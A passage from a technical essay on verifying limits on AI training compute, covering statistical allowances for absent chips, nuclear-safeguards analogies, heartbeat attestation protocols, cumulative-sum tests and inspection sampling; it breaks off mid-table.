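As clusters grow, the permitted fraction levels off at a higher value if the absence rate itself varies from day to day. Adding chips doesn't average out this variation, because a bad driver or a shortage of parts can raise the rate as much in a large cluster as in a small one. If the rate has a standard deviation σ of 0.2 percentage points, as in an earlier example, the fraction falls towards u + zσ, about 1.6%, and a million-chip cluster needs an allowance of about 16,200 missing chips.

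### The size at which the two demands collide

Let C be the largest number of chips that the verifier is willing to lose track of. A cautious verifier assumes that a violator can use the whole allowance, so it insists on A ≤ C. The operator insists on an allowance at least as large as the statistical limit. Both can have what they want only if

nu + z√(m × nu(1 − u)) ≤ C,

where m is again the number of chips that fail together. This is a quadratic inequality in √n. Writing b for z√(m × u(1 − u)), the largest roster that satisfies it is

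n = [(√(b² + 4uC) − b) / 2u]².

With u at 1%, C at 1,000 and independent failures, b is about 0.307 and n is about 90,700 chips. On a roster of that size, 907 chips are absent on average, which leaves a margin of 93 for chance variation. On a larger roster, any allowance would either cause an honest operator to fail more than once in 1,000 rounds or let more than 1,000 chips go missing. The limit drops to about 76,000 chips if servers of eight chips fail together, and to about 45,000 if racks of 72 do.

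The next table gives the limit for other absence rates and caps, assuming failures are independent. The rates span the 0.1 to 1.5% estimated earlier for an ordinary day.

| Absence rate | Largest roster, cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74,000 | 907,000 | 9.7 million |
| 0.4% | 18,000 | 227,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1% | 7,400 | 91,000 | 970,000 |
| 1.5% | 4,900 | 61,000 | 650,000 |

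The largest cluster the rule can handle is always a little smaller than C / u, so halving the absence rate u roughly doubles that size. An operator who repairs chips faster can therefore run a larger cluster under the same cap. With a cap of 1,000, a cluster of 400,000 chips would need an absence rate of at most about 0.23%, or 0.11% if whole racks fail together. The largest sites of late 2026 may already be around this size. A site with the computing power of a million H100s would hold about 400,000 chips if each were as fast as 2.5 H100s.

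If the cap counts computing power instead of chips, 1,000 H100s are equivalent to about 400 of those newer chips, and the largest roster drops to about 35,000 at an absence rate of 1%.

A less cautious verifier could, in principle, accept much larger clusters if it knew for certain that exactly 1% of chips were absent on average. It could then subtract the expected 1,000 or 10,000 absences and look only at the excess. To catch a diversion of 1,000 chips in 999 rounds out of 1,000, while keeping false alarms to one in 1,000, the diversion would have to be at least 6.18 standard deviations of the number of absences, or 3.09 for each kind of error. This works for clusters of up to 2.6 million chips if chips fail independently, or up to 330,000 if they fail eight at a time, as whole servers.

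This advantage disappears when the absence rate drifts. If the rate varies by 0.2 percentage points from day to day, the verifier can catch the same diversion only in clusters of up to about 80,000 chips, which is below the cautious rule's limit with a steady rate. The operator could also overstate its absence rate from the start. Trusting the stated rate is therefore a poor way to extend an absence-only rule to clusters of several hundred thousand chips.

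### Nuclear inspectors have the same conflict

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its central measure is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts are the same for a laboratory as for a large factory, because enough plutonium for a bomb is equally dangerous wherever it was stolen from.

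Measurement error, by contrast, grows with the size of the plant. The hardest case is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Much of the material is in solution, spread over tanks and pipes, so the operator has to estimate it from volumes and samples. At the end of an accounting period, the operator compares the plutonium it can find with the amount expected from its records. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". It can come from measurement error, residue stuck in the equipment, or theft.

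The Rokkasho plant in Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. According to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through it each year, while measurement errors at such plants are typically around 1%. Lyman gives the formula that the IAEA used for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect:

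E = 3.29 × σ × T.

Here σ is the relative measurement error and T is the amount of plutonium that passes through the facility between two full inventories. The factor 3.29 is the sum of 1.645 standard deviations for a 5% risk of a false alarm and another 1.645 for a 5% risk of missing a diversion. The calculation above has the same structure, in which 6.18 was twice 3.09.

For Rokkasho, with an error of 1% and one full inventory a year, the formula gives a smallest detectable loss of 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. This figure implies that the plant would handle about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same error, a plant could handle at most 243 kg between inventories. A small German plant at Karlsruhe, which closed in 1990, produced around 300 kg a year, so its smallest detectable loss would have been about 10 kg. Karlsruhe was therefore near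 the limit for accounting alone, while Rokkasho's throughput would be about thirty times that limit.

Lyman describes an accident at Thorp, a British plant with about the same capacity as Rokkasho, where a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium and nobody noticed for eight months. The staff who account for nuclear material found the first sign of the leak, before any safety instrument detected it. But 190 kg is almost 24 significant quantities, and it is still less than the 246 kg that the formula gives for a plant of this size.

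Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA's outside advisers recommended detecting a diversion with 90 to 95% probability and keeping false alarms below 5%. When the agency could not do this for one significant quantity at large plants, it at first adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect. The equivalent for a cluster would be to raise the allowance until honest operators pass and then declare the result acceptable. Lyman found that the looser goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991, and suspected that embarrassment may have been one reason.

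The fixed quantity survived. Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007), in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities*, give the objective at Rokkasho as detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within one month, and state that accounting alone cannot meet it at a large plant. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that the people designing the inspections always recognised this. Inspectors therefore added other kinds of evidence:

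- more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, which include equipment that follows the solution in 92 tanks
- about 70 surveillance cameras
- a laboratory on the site, so that samples need not travel to Austria
- checks of the material in process about every ten days instead of once a month
- inspectors on site at all times.

Over about ten years, the inspectors also checked whether the plant matched its design. All this was expensive, and not all of it worked well. Durst and colleagues note that laboratory results were still slow to arrive and inspectors had to process much of the monitoring data by hand. Ehinger and Johnson recommend using fewer cameras in future because reviewing the pictures takes so much of inspectors' time.

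It is unclear whether the system would meet the 8 kg goal. Lyman found no report claiming that it would. He also points out that its designers credited its progress mainly to full cooperation between Japan, the operator and the IAEA, which a verifier can't count on between rival states. The system also hasn't been tested in routine operation at full capacity. In September, nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reported that the owner had repeatedly postponed the plant's completion.

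Even so, the IAEA's approach to size is a useful model. Durst and colleagues conclude that what inspectors need depends largely on how much material passes through a plant. Ordinary accounting will probably do for a small experimental line, while a very large plant needs additional measures. An agreement on AI could likewise use a simple count for small clusters and require other evidence for large ones, instead of granting an ever larger allowance.

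### Where chips differ from plutonium

Chips are separate objects, and each signs its reports with its own key, so the verifier can count the valid reports exactly, however large the cluster. Plutonium in solution has no identifiable items to count, and measuring it introduces the 1% error. If 8 kg is missing from the accounts at Rokkasho, inspectors may be unable to tell whether anyone took it. With chips, the uncertainty is about why the missing ones did not report, and someone can settle that by going to look at them.

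The IAEA can verify fresh reactor fuel by counting the finished assemblies, so a store of fuel assemblies is a closer parallel to a GPU cluster than a reprocessing plant is. Nobody could track each gram of plutonium in a tank from its origin, but Shavit proposes monitoring the chip supply chain so that every chip is accounted for from the factory onwards and no owner can understate its total.

In other respects the chip verifier's task is harder than the plutonium inspector's. Chips can stop responding because of a driver bug, a problem that doesn't arise with plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays about the same from year to year, whereas the number of chips that matters falls as algorithms improve, so the parties would have to revisit the cap regularly.

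Even the nuclear figure is in dispute. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, which would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kg. Negotiators should expect a similar argument over any fixed number of chips.

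### Splitting a cluster on paper

If the allowance depends on cluster size, operators have an incentive to draw cluster boundaries in their favor. Under the statistical limit, a single cluster of 100,000 chips gets an allowance of 1,097. If the operator registers the same chips as 100 clusters of 1,000, without changing the hardware, each cluster gets 19.7 by the formula, for a total of about 1,970 (or 2,100 with the exact limit of 21 per cluster). About 1,000 chips are broken on an average day either way, so the unused allowance grows from 97 chips to about 970.

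Splitting a cluster into k equal parts multiplies the total margin for chance by √k. The effect is stronger when whole servers fail together. Each of the 100 small clusters may then be missing 48 chips, or 4,800 in total, compared with 1,275 for the undivided cluster.

An operator gains nothing by splitting a cluster under a fixed fraction, because 1.5% of each part adds up to 1.5% of the whole. A fixed number per cluster gives the strongest incentive to split, since an operator with 100,000 chips in 100 clusters, each allowed 1,000 missing chips, could lose them all and still pass. Taking the smaller of two limits prevents this, but the operator can still have 2,100 chips missing by splitting into clusters too small to reach the cap.

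Splitting causes more false alarms for an honest operator. With 100 clusters, each with a daily failure risk of one in 1,000, at least one fails on nearly 10% of days. Reducing the risk for the whole group to one in 1,000 would require an allowance of 26 chips per cluster, raising the total allowance to 2,600. An operator could cite its many false alarms to make a reasonable-sounding case for this larger allowance.

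### Counting across the whole fleet

The obvious remedy is to add up an operator's absent chips across all its clusters and compare the total with one limit. An operator with 100,000 chips could then have up to 1,097 absent, however it divided them into clusters. The IAEA made a comparable change after finding undeclared nuclear material in the early 1990s. Until then it had concentrated on individual declared facilities, and it now plans its inspections around each state as a whole.

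The IAEA has to guard against borrowing, in which a state fills a gap at one facility with material from another during an inspection. Borrowing would not help a chip operator in a fleet-wide count as long as each key appears on only one roster, because a chip moved to another site can still attest only with its own key.

Deciding whose chips belong together is harder. A company could put each building under a different subsidiary, so the agreement would have to count by ultimate owner. If the government itself might be the violator, the verifier would have to count by state, because a government could collect a few hundred chips from each of several companies. Counting by state has a nuclear precedent. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states under the nonproliferation treaties already declare how much nuclear material they have and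 where, across their whole territory, and considers a similar system for AI chips.

A fleet-wide count should add to the site limits instead of replacing them. Kuperman and colleagues criticise the IAEA for relaxing checks at individual facilities when it is confident about the state as a whole, because this approach depends on finding every secret facility. For chips, a fleet total alone would also allow all the absences to fall at one site. An operator with ten sites of 100,000 chips each could remove several thousand from one site if few were missing from the other nine.

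Pooling clusters into a single roster reduces the allowance more when the clusters are small. Ten sites of 100,000 chips each have a combined statistical allowance of 10,970 missing chips, and pooling them into one roster of a million lowers it to 10,307, a reduction of only about 6%. A thousand clusters of 1,000 chips each would have a combined allowance of 21,000, which pooling would cut by about half. If the verifier uses only the statistical limit, it could therefore pool the small clusters and lose little by leaving the large ones separate.

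With a cap on missing chips, pooling the sites matters at every size. If each of the ten sites may lose 1,000 chips, the operator can hide 10,000 in total. A cap of 1,000 on the whole fleet would prevent this, but even with no shared faults, an honest operator with a million chips could meet it only with an absence rate of about 0.09%, just below the range estimated for real clusters.

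## Can repeated rounds expose an operator who always stays within the allowance?

If each round is judged separately, an operator can use the same allowance every day. In the running example, with whole-rack failures and an average of 1,000 broken chips, the allowance of 1,825 leaves 825 chips for hidden use. An operator that uses this whole margin for a year gains 825 chip-years of computation. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s takes about 790 chip-years, so the operator could finish one within the year without failing a round.

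The verifier keeps the results of all those rounds, however, and can judge them together.

### Limits on one chip and on the total

The agreement could add a limit on how long any one chip may be absent, such as 30 days in any 90. The limit should apply to the chip's total absence in that period, because otherwise a single report from the chip would restart the count. The agreement could also limit the total absent chip-hours across all chips over a period.

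The table shows how four patterns would fare under three assumed limits: 1,825 absences per round, 30 days of absence per chip, and about 2.5 million absent chip-hours in 90 days (an average of 1,173 absent chips). In each case, the hidden chips are in addition to 1,000 that are really broken.

| Hidden chips | Limit per round | Limit per chip | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips for one day | Fails | Passes | Passes |
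| The same 100 chips for 90 days | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 300 at a time for 90 days, different ones each week | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 100 at a time for 90 days, different ones each week | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The per-chip limit mainly affects chips that have left the site. The operator would have to bring a chip back from another city before its 30 days ran out, unless the chip could answer the verifier's challenge from there. Rotation is much easier with chips still in their racks, because the operator can list one group of servers as broken this week and another group next week, and move the hidden job from the first group to the second.

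Some genuine repairs also take a long time. With 1,000 chips absent on average and an average repair time of four days, about 250 chips go absent each day. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, about 50 chips a year would exceed a 30-day limit, and more than 2,700 would exceed a 14-day limit. Exceeding the limit should therefore not fail the round by itself, but the operator should have to either produce the chip or prove that it is dead and remove it from the roster.

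### Measuring how long a chip is away

A daily round is a poor way to measure absent chip-hours, because a chip that reports at noon and is then absent until the next noon is never recorded as missing. To measure absences properly, the verifier needs signals far more often than once a day.

Researchers on small networked devices worked on this problem because they worried about theft. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016), in *DARPA*, start from the observation that an attacker who wants to extract a device's secret key by opening it up has to switch it off or take it away, typically for hours or weeks. Their protocol, whose name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks, therefore treats absence as a possible sign of capture. It works as follows:

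1. At regular intervals, every device broadcasts a heartbeat, a short signed message with the current time.
2. Its neighbours check the message, log it and pass it on, until every device has a record of every other device's heartbeat.
3. At the next attestation, the verifier collects the logs and looks for gaps.

The interval between heartbeats, plus a margin for network delay and clock differences, must be shorter than the minimum time an attacker needs to capture a device. A captured device then misses at least one heartbeat. The attacker may later use the stolen key to forge the missing message, but by then the other devices have recorded the gap. This works even if the attacker captures every device except one, and the verifier doesn't need to know which device was not captured.

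A gap does not prove that a device was captured, because devices also crash and messages get lost. Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false positives because they mainly want to avoid missing a real attack. The version of the protocol that uses the fewest resources reports only whether any device was absent at any time, not which one, and for 100,000 accelerators the answer would always be yes.

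Kohnhäuser (2019), in *Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems*, criticises the DARPA protocol because a single lost heartbeat can make the whole network look compromised, and because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of devices. For 100,000 chips, that would be about 10 billion messages per heartbeat. The thesis presents two successors that cope better with outages, SCAPI and PASTA, which he developed with colleagues.

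In SCAPI, a leader device issues a new secret key in each period, and devices pass it on only to those that hold the current key. A device that is absent for a whole period misses the new key and is locked out. Roughly one message per device is enough, and in a simulation a new key reached 500,000 devices in under 2.4 seconds. If the leader fails, the other devices elect a replacement. When the verifier must identify exactly which devices are healthy, SCAPI tolerates the loss of up to half the devices. It still produces false positives when devices lose contact. In simulations of devices moving around a square kilometre, the first false positive came after 2.5 days on average with 35 devices and after 73 days with 55, because devices in a denser network meet more often.

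PASTA has no permanent leader. Groups of devices regularly sign a joint token that records which devices took part and when. A device counts as healthy if it appears in a valid token whose age is less than the time the shortest possible attack would take. Each device's absence is therefore timed separately, and devices have twice as long to check in as SCAPI allows for the same level of security.

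PASTA can also readmit a group that has lost contact with the rest, on the assumption that an attacker can tamper with only a few devices at once. If five devices have been cut off for long enough that an attacker could have tampered with at most four, at least one must still be sound. Since that device signs tokens only with healthy partners, its signature indicates that the other devices in its tokens are healthy too. But Kohnhäuser notes that without a recent token, other devices cannot distinguish an unreachable device from a compromised one.

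These protocols suit devices that are rarely offline for as long as a physical capture would take. In a GPU cluster, a legitimate repair takes days, which is long enough for many physical attacks. If every long absence counted as a capture, the verifier would flag hundreds of new devices a day. The assumption that an attacker can handle only a few devices at once is also doubtful when the attacker owns the building and employs the technicians.

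Frequent heartbeats are still useful because they show when each absence began and ended, so the operator can't hide hours of use between rounds. An inspector can use them to choose which returning chips to examine, because someone could have copied a chip's key during a long absence. If chips also log one another's heartbeats, the verifier can collect the logs after the outside connection fails and confirm that the chips were there all along.

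### Adding up the rounds

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. The agency's inspection goal covers both. Inspectors check periodically during the year for abrupt diversion, and compare the records with the stock over the whole accounting period to rule out a gradual loss. For a GPU cluster, a limit per round corresponds to the periodic check and a limit on total chip-hours to the full accounting.

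The deadline for nuclear inspectors to detect missing material depends on how long it would take to turn that material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Hidden chips are closer to the slow end of this range, since 1,000 H100s need nine and a half months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The verifier can therefore collect evidence for several weeks.

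If the operator hides 300 chips, an average of 1,300 are absent instead of 1,000. With whole-rack failures, the standard deviation of one count is 267, as calculated earlier, so an excess of 300 is only 1.1 standard deviations, which is not unusual. Over ten independent rounds, the excess adds up to 3,000, while the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √10, to 844. The excess is then about 3.6 standard deviations, which an honest operator would almost never produce by chance.

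But ten daily rounds are not independent, because many of the same chips are absent from one day to the next. If every repair takes four days, counts one day apart have a correlation of 0.75, which falls to 0.5 after two days, 0.25 after three and zero after four. For n daily rounds, with n at least 4, the standard deviation of the total is

267 × √(4n − 5).

For ten rounds, this gives a standard deviation of 1,580 instead of 844, so the excess of 3,000 is only 1.9 standard deviations. Ten daily rounds provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. The verifier needs 39 days to reach 3.6 standard deviations. If repair times vary widely around the four-day average, it needs about 11 weeks, because a few long repairs affect many consecutive counts.

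The same formula gives the effect of a limit on the total. The next table uses limits that an honest operator would exceed in one period out of 1,000 and assumes that the violator uses each limit in full.

| Period for the total | Average absences allowed | Hidden chips, on average | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,825 | 825 | 11.5 months |
| 30 days | 1,295 | 295 | 2.7 years |
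| 90 days | 1,173 | 173 | 4.6 years |
| 1 year | 1,086 | 86 | 9.2 years |

Days with more missing accelerators and days with fewer average out over a longer period, so the limit can be much closer to the true average. But a verifier that looks only at yearly totals may learn about a diversion a year late.

Research on nuclear accounting suggests that frequent rounds would not make a slow diversion more likely to be detected. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for Sandia National Laboratories' accounting software, summarises work by Avenhaus and Jaech. For a slow loss over a fixed time, with a fixed risk of false alarms, the most powerful test uses only the total for the whole time. Monthly balances therefore do not raise the best achievable chance of detecting a slow loss by the end of three months, though they can show when the loss happened and help against abrupt diversion.

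### The cumulative-sum test

A verifier does not know when a diversion will start or how large it will be. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a comparison of tests for successive nuclear material balances, points out that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest. In *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, Markin and Shipley (1982) therefore judged several tests by both the expected time to detect a loss and the chance of detecting an abrupt one.

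Among the tests they compared was Page's test, a cumulative-sum test that keeps a running total of the excess and returns it to zero whenever it would become negative. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page’s trend test* gives the formula

Pᵢ = max(Pᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k, 0),

with an alarm when Pᵢ exceeds a threshold h. For a cluster, yᵢ is the number of absent chips in round i minus the expected number. The constant k is the excess that the verifier is prepared to ignore in each round. A common choice is half the loss it wants to detect, so k is 150 for a diversion of 300 chips. The threshold h controls how often false alarms occur.

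With an expected 1,000 absences, the verifier therefore subtracts 1,150 from each count and adds the result to the running total. If the rounds were independent, a threshold of about 1,220 would give an average of one false alarm per 1,000 rounds. In this made-up example, the operator starts hiding 300 chips on day 4.

| Day | Absent chips | Minus 1,150 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | −130 | 0 |
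| 2 | 1,240 | +90 | 90 |
| 3 | 960 | −190 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,310 | +160 | 160 |
| 5 | 1,090 | −60 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,540 | +390 | 490 |
| 7 | 1,280 | +130 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,190 | +40 | 660 |
| 9 | 1,470 | +320 | 980 |
| 10 | 1,230 | +80 | 1,060 |
| 11 | 1,390 | +240 | 1,300 (alarm) |

No single day comes close to the limit of 1,825. The return to zero prevents the operator from using good weeks to offset later bad ones. On average, the alarm would come after about nine independent rounds.

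If repairs take four days, the simplest correction is to use only every fourth round, because those rounds have no broken chips in common. A threshold of about 900 then gives one false alarm in 1,000 days, and the test detects 300 hidden chips after 26 days on average instead of nine. The next table gives results for other diversions, calculated with a standard approximation and with k and h adjusted to each. Detection in an individual case could easily take twice as long.

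| Hidden chips | Average time to an alarm | Computation by then |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 days | 16 chip-years |
| 300 | 26 days | 21 chip-years |
| 100 | 4 months | 33 chip-years |
| 50 | 8.5 months | 35 chip-years |

Even the slowest of these alarms comes before the hidden chips have done 5% of the 790 chip-years of work that 10²⁵ operations require. Correlated rounds make detection slower, but still fast enough. A small k is better for detecting slow losses and a large k for abrupt ones, so the verifier has to choose which to look for. It could also run two tests side by side, as Sandia National Laboratories suggests, but it would have to raise both thresholds to keep false alarms equally rare.

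Nuclear accountants handle correlation in a more refined way, by subtracting from each balance the part that earlier balances predict and testing what remains. According to Sandia National Laboratories, this makes thresholds easier to set, and Page's test on the adjusted figures works well for many patterns of loss. But it would not make a cluster's daily rounds as useful as independent ones. If 300 chips go missing and stay missing, yesterday's count already predicts most of today's excess, so the adjustment removes most of the signal along with the noise.

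### Where the baseline comes from

All these results assume that the verifier knows the honest average, and this is the test's main weakness. Adding up rounds reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a wrong baseline. If a driver bug raises the real absence rate from 1% to 1.3%, the counts look like those of an operator that has hidden 300 chips, and the alarm comes just as fast. Given how much Meta's monthly failure rates varied, an honest operator could expect such alarms regularly.

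A dishonest operator can exploit the same weakness from the start. Suppose only 200 of its chips are broken on an average day, but it leaves another 800 out of the rounds while the verifier measures the baseline. The operator may lose nothing by this, because those 800 chips can already be working on the hidden job. The verifier then accepts 1,000 missing chips as normal. Even the limit on yearly totals would leave 886 chips for hidden use, enough for 10²⁵ operations in less than 11 months.

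If the baseline is updated from recent data, the operator can also raise it gradually. For example, if the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days and the operator hides two more chips each day, the baseline lags the current number of missing chips by about 31, far less than the 150 that the test ignores in each round. An alarm would still come after roughly 500 days, compared with 1,000 for an honest operator. Without a fixed ceiling, the operator would have hidden 730 chips after one year, and the verifier would regard most of them as normal breakage.

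Comparable clusters are an unreliable source for the baseline because their failure rates can be very different, as those of Meta's two research clusters were. If 1,000 absences were normal at the larger cluster's rate, only 360 would be normal at the smaller cluster's rate, assuming equal repair times. An operator with the lower rate could hide 640 chips if its baseline came from the other cluster. Comparisons are more useful for explaining sudden changes. If a driver bug caused the change, absences should rise at the same time in other clusters with the same chips and driver. Those clusters would have to belong to different owners, because a single operator could inflate the absences in all of its own clusters.

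Manufacturers' return data would provide a check from outside the cluster. An operator who hides 300 chips by rotation, listing each one as broken for four days, would report 75 false failures a day, or more than 27,000 a year, on top of the 250 real ones each day. Software faults usually clear within hours, so a four-day absence suggests a hardware repair, and many of those should lead to a returned part or an order for a new one. If the manufacturer has no record of these returns or orders, the operator would need to explain why. But returns may arrive weeks late, an operator can repair some faults on site, and a manufacturer from the operator's own country may not be impartial.

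Nuclear research supports the general idea of looking for inconsistencies. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* analyses how inspectors can check an operator's figures over a series of periods. It finds that inspectors have more chances to detect false data because the operator has to keep it consistent. Someone who invents failures at a data centre likewise has to invent matching repair times, spare parts and technicians' shifts, and keep them plausible for months.

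The agreement could instead fix a reference rate in advance, so that the operator cannot influence it by leaving chips out of rounds. With a reference rate of 1%, an operator whose true rate is 0.2% would still have the 886 chips calculated above, but the number could not grow. A reference rate of 0.4% would reduce the number to about 255 under the yearly limit, and those chips would take three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. But an honest operator with a true rate of 1% would fail almost immediately and have to repair its chips faster or show that the extra missing chips are broken.

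A fixed rate is probably the best baseline of the three, with data from other clusters and manufacturers to help judge requests for an exception. The two sides could review the rate once a year, using evidence from many sites rather than the operator's own recent counts. Even then, repeated rounds can only show that more chips are missing than the rate allows. Someone has to examine the missing chips within that rate to establish whether they are broken.

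## Can checking the missing chips replace a stricter threshold?

An inspector can often tell a broken chip from a diverted one by examining it in person. The verifier can therefore divide absences into explained ones, for which the operator has supplied evidence that the verifier can check, and unexplained ones.

The rule then needs a generous limit on all absences and a small limit on unexplained ones. Suppose the operator of 100,000 chips may have 3,000 absent, but only 50 without an explanation. A driver fault that raises absences from 1,000 to 2,000 no longer makes an honest operator fail, provided the operator can explain all but 50 of them. A violator can still divert 50 chips without lying, but 50 H100s would need almost 16 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. To divert more, it has to file false explanations, and an inspector may test any of them.

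For this to work, the operator has to explain absences quickly. In the running example, roughly 250 chips go absent each day. If the operator takes a day to document each absence, about 250 chips are unexplained at any moment and the round fails. If it takes four hours, about 42 are unexplained. Most explanations would therefore have to be automatic records, such as a fault log, a repair ticket and the chip's current rack or shelf. The operator produces these records itself, so they prove little, but they commit it to claims that an inspector can test.

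### What evidence can explain an absence?

The operator could put a broken chip in a sealed cabinet and show it to an inspector, who compares its serial number with the roster. However, the object in the cabinet may be a replica with a copied serial number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme to ship servers to China illegally and show inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers.

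Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works, and suggest a signed attestation from the powered-on chip as stronger proof of identity. A dead chip fails both tests, as does a replica. Some missing chips are only partly broken, though, and may run on a test bench long enough to sign a challenge. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, which makes it harder to fake than a sticker, but an inspector may have to take the board apart to read it.

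A manufacturer's receipt for a returned chip comes from someone other than the operator. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness, partly because people can forge documents. The verifier should therefore get confirmation directly from the manufacturer. Even a genuine receipt shows only that the chip arrived. If the manufacturer repairs the chip and sells it to someone else, the chip has to be added to the new owner's roster, or the verifier loses track of it.

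Witnessed destruction removes a chip for good. An operator could falsely report chips as melted, so Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction and install unattended cameras. Alternatively, the operator could be required to store the chips until they are obsolete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes verified decommissioning for any AI chip declared inoperable or obsolete, much like the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. The inspector must establish the chip's identity before it is destroyed, because nobody can re-examine a replica once it has melted.

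Few chips should need such treatment. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the running example's roster of 100,000 would lose 450 chips a year. Llama 3's training had 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs. If all of them had led to replacements, the rate would have been about 6% a year, or 17 chips a day on the same roster. Inspectors could plausibly examine that many. Most other absences end when the same chip comes back and signs a report.

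### How many absent chips does an inspector need to see?

The verifier can test explanations by sampling. Suppose N chips are absent, the operator has diverted D of them, and an inspector asks to see n at random. The chance that the sample contains no diverted chip is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip, this must be no more than 5%. A close approximation for the required sample is

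n = (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/D)),

rounded up. The table compares sampling the 1,000 absent chips with sampling the whole roster of 100,000.

| Diverted chips | Checks among 1,000 absent chips | Checks among all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 258 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 950 | 95,000 |

Sampling the absent chips takes about a hundredth as many checks as sampling the whole roster, because the round has already accounted for the other 99,000 chips. It also interrupts less work, because the absent chips are already out of use. In a cost estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, 2,950 checks across the roster would take away as much computing time as stopping the entire cluster for three days.

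The saving depends on diverted chips being unable to report. If the operator has copied a diverted chip's key, or can relay the verifier's challenge to the chip in another city, that chip counts as present and a sample of absent chips will never include it. So the verifier still needs some checks on the chips that count as present.

If a replica fools the inspector half the time, finding at least one of 100 diverted chips takes nearly 60 checks instead of 29. Mismatches can also come from honest mistakes. If 1% of an operator's records give the wrong shelf, there is a 25% chance that at least one of 29 chips will not be where its record says. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a search and a larger sample rather than an accusation.

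A single diverted chip is very hard to find, but it computes so slowly that the verifier has time to look. Suppose an inspector checks ten randomly chosen absent chips every week. If 100 of the 1,000 absent chips were diverted, the chance of finding at least one reaches 95% after about three weeks. With ten diverted chips it takes about 30 weeks, and with one almost six years. In each case, the diverted chips have by then done about 300 chip-weeks of work. That is less than six chip-years, or under 1% of the 790 that H100s need for 10²⁵ operations.

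The operator must not be able to fetch a chip back after learning that the inspector has chosen it. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a named chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. This suits export controls, where the question is whether the chip is still in the country. But 48 hours is long enough to retrieve a chip from a warehouse across town. To detect diversion within a country, inspectors would have to be on site already or direct a live video tour at short notice. A video tour is cheaper, but the operator might substitute a computer-generated feed, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector give unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

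### Shavit's formula for the whole roster

Shavit's 2023 proposal uses random inspections more broadly, to find chips that took part in a forbidden training run even if they report normally. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read these fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The operator would then have to show which training run produced each fingerprint.

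The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T.

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the size of the run in operations, a the number of operations a chip performs per day, and C the number of chips the operator owns. T is the length of the run in days, Tₘ the length of the monitoring period, and f the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. The run needs H / aT chips, so H / aTC is the share of the operator's chips that took part. The last bracketed factor inside the logarithm is the chance that a chip that took part has saved at least one fingerprint.

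For example, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days would occupy about 3,800 H100s at full speed, or 3.8% of a roster of 100,000. With one fingerprint every ten days, 95% of those chips would hold evidence after a month. Each inspection would therefore have a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and about 63 inspections a month would give a 90% chance of catching the run. The table below shows Shavit's results for other cases, converted to inspections per year. A dash means the owner has too few chips to complete the run within a year.

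| Training run | Operations | Owner has 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
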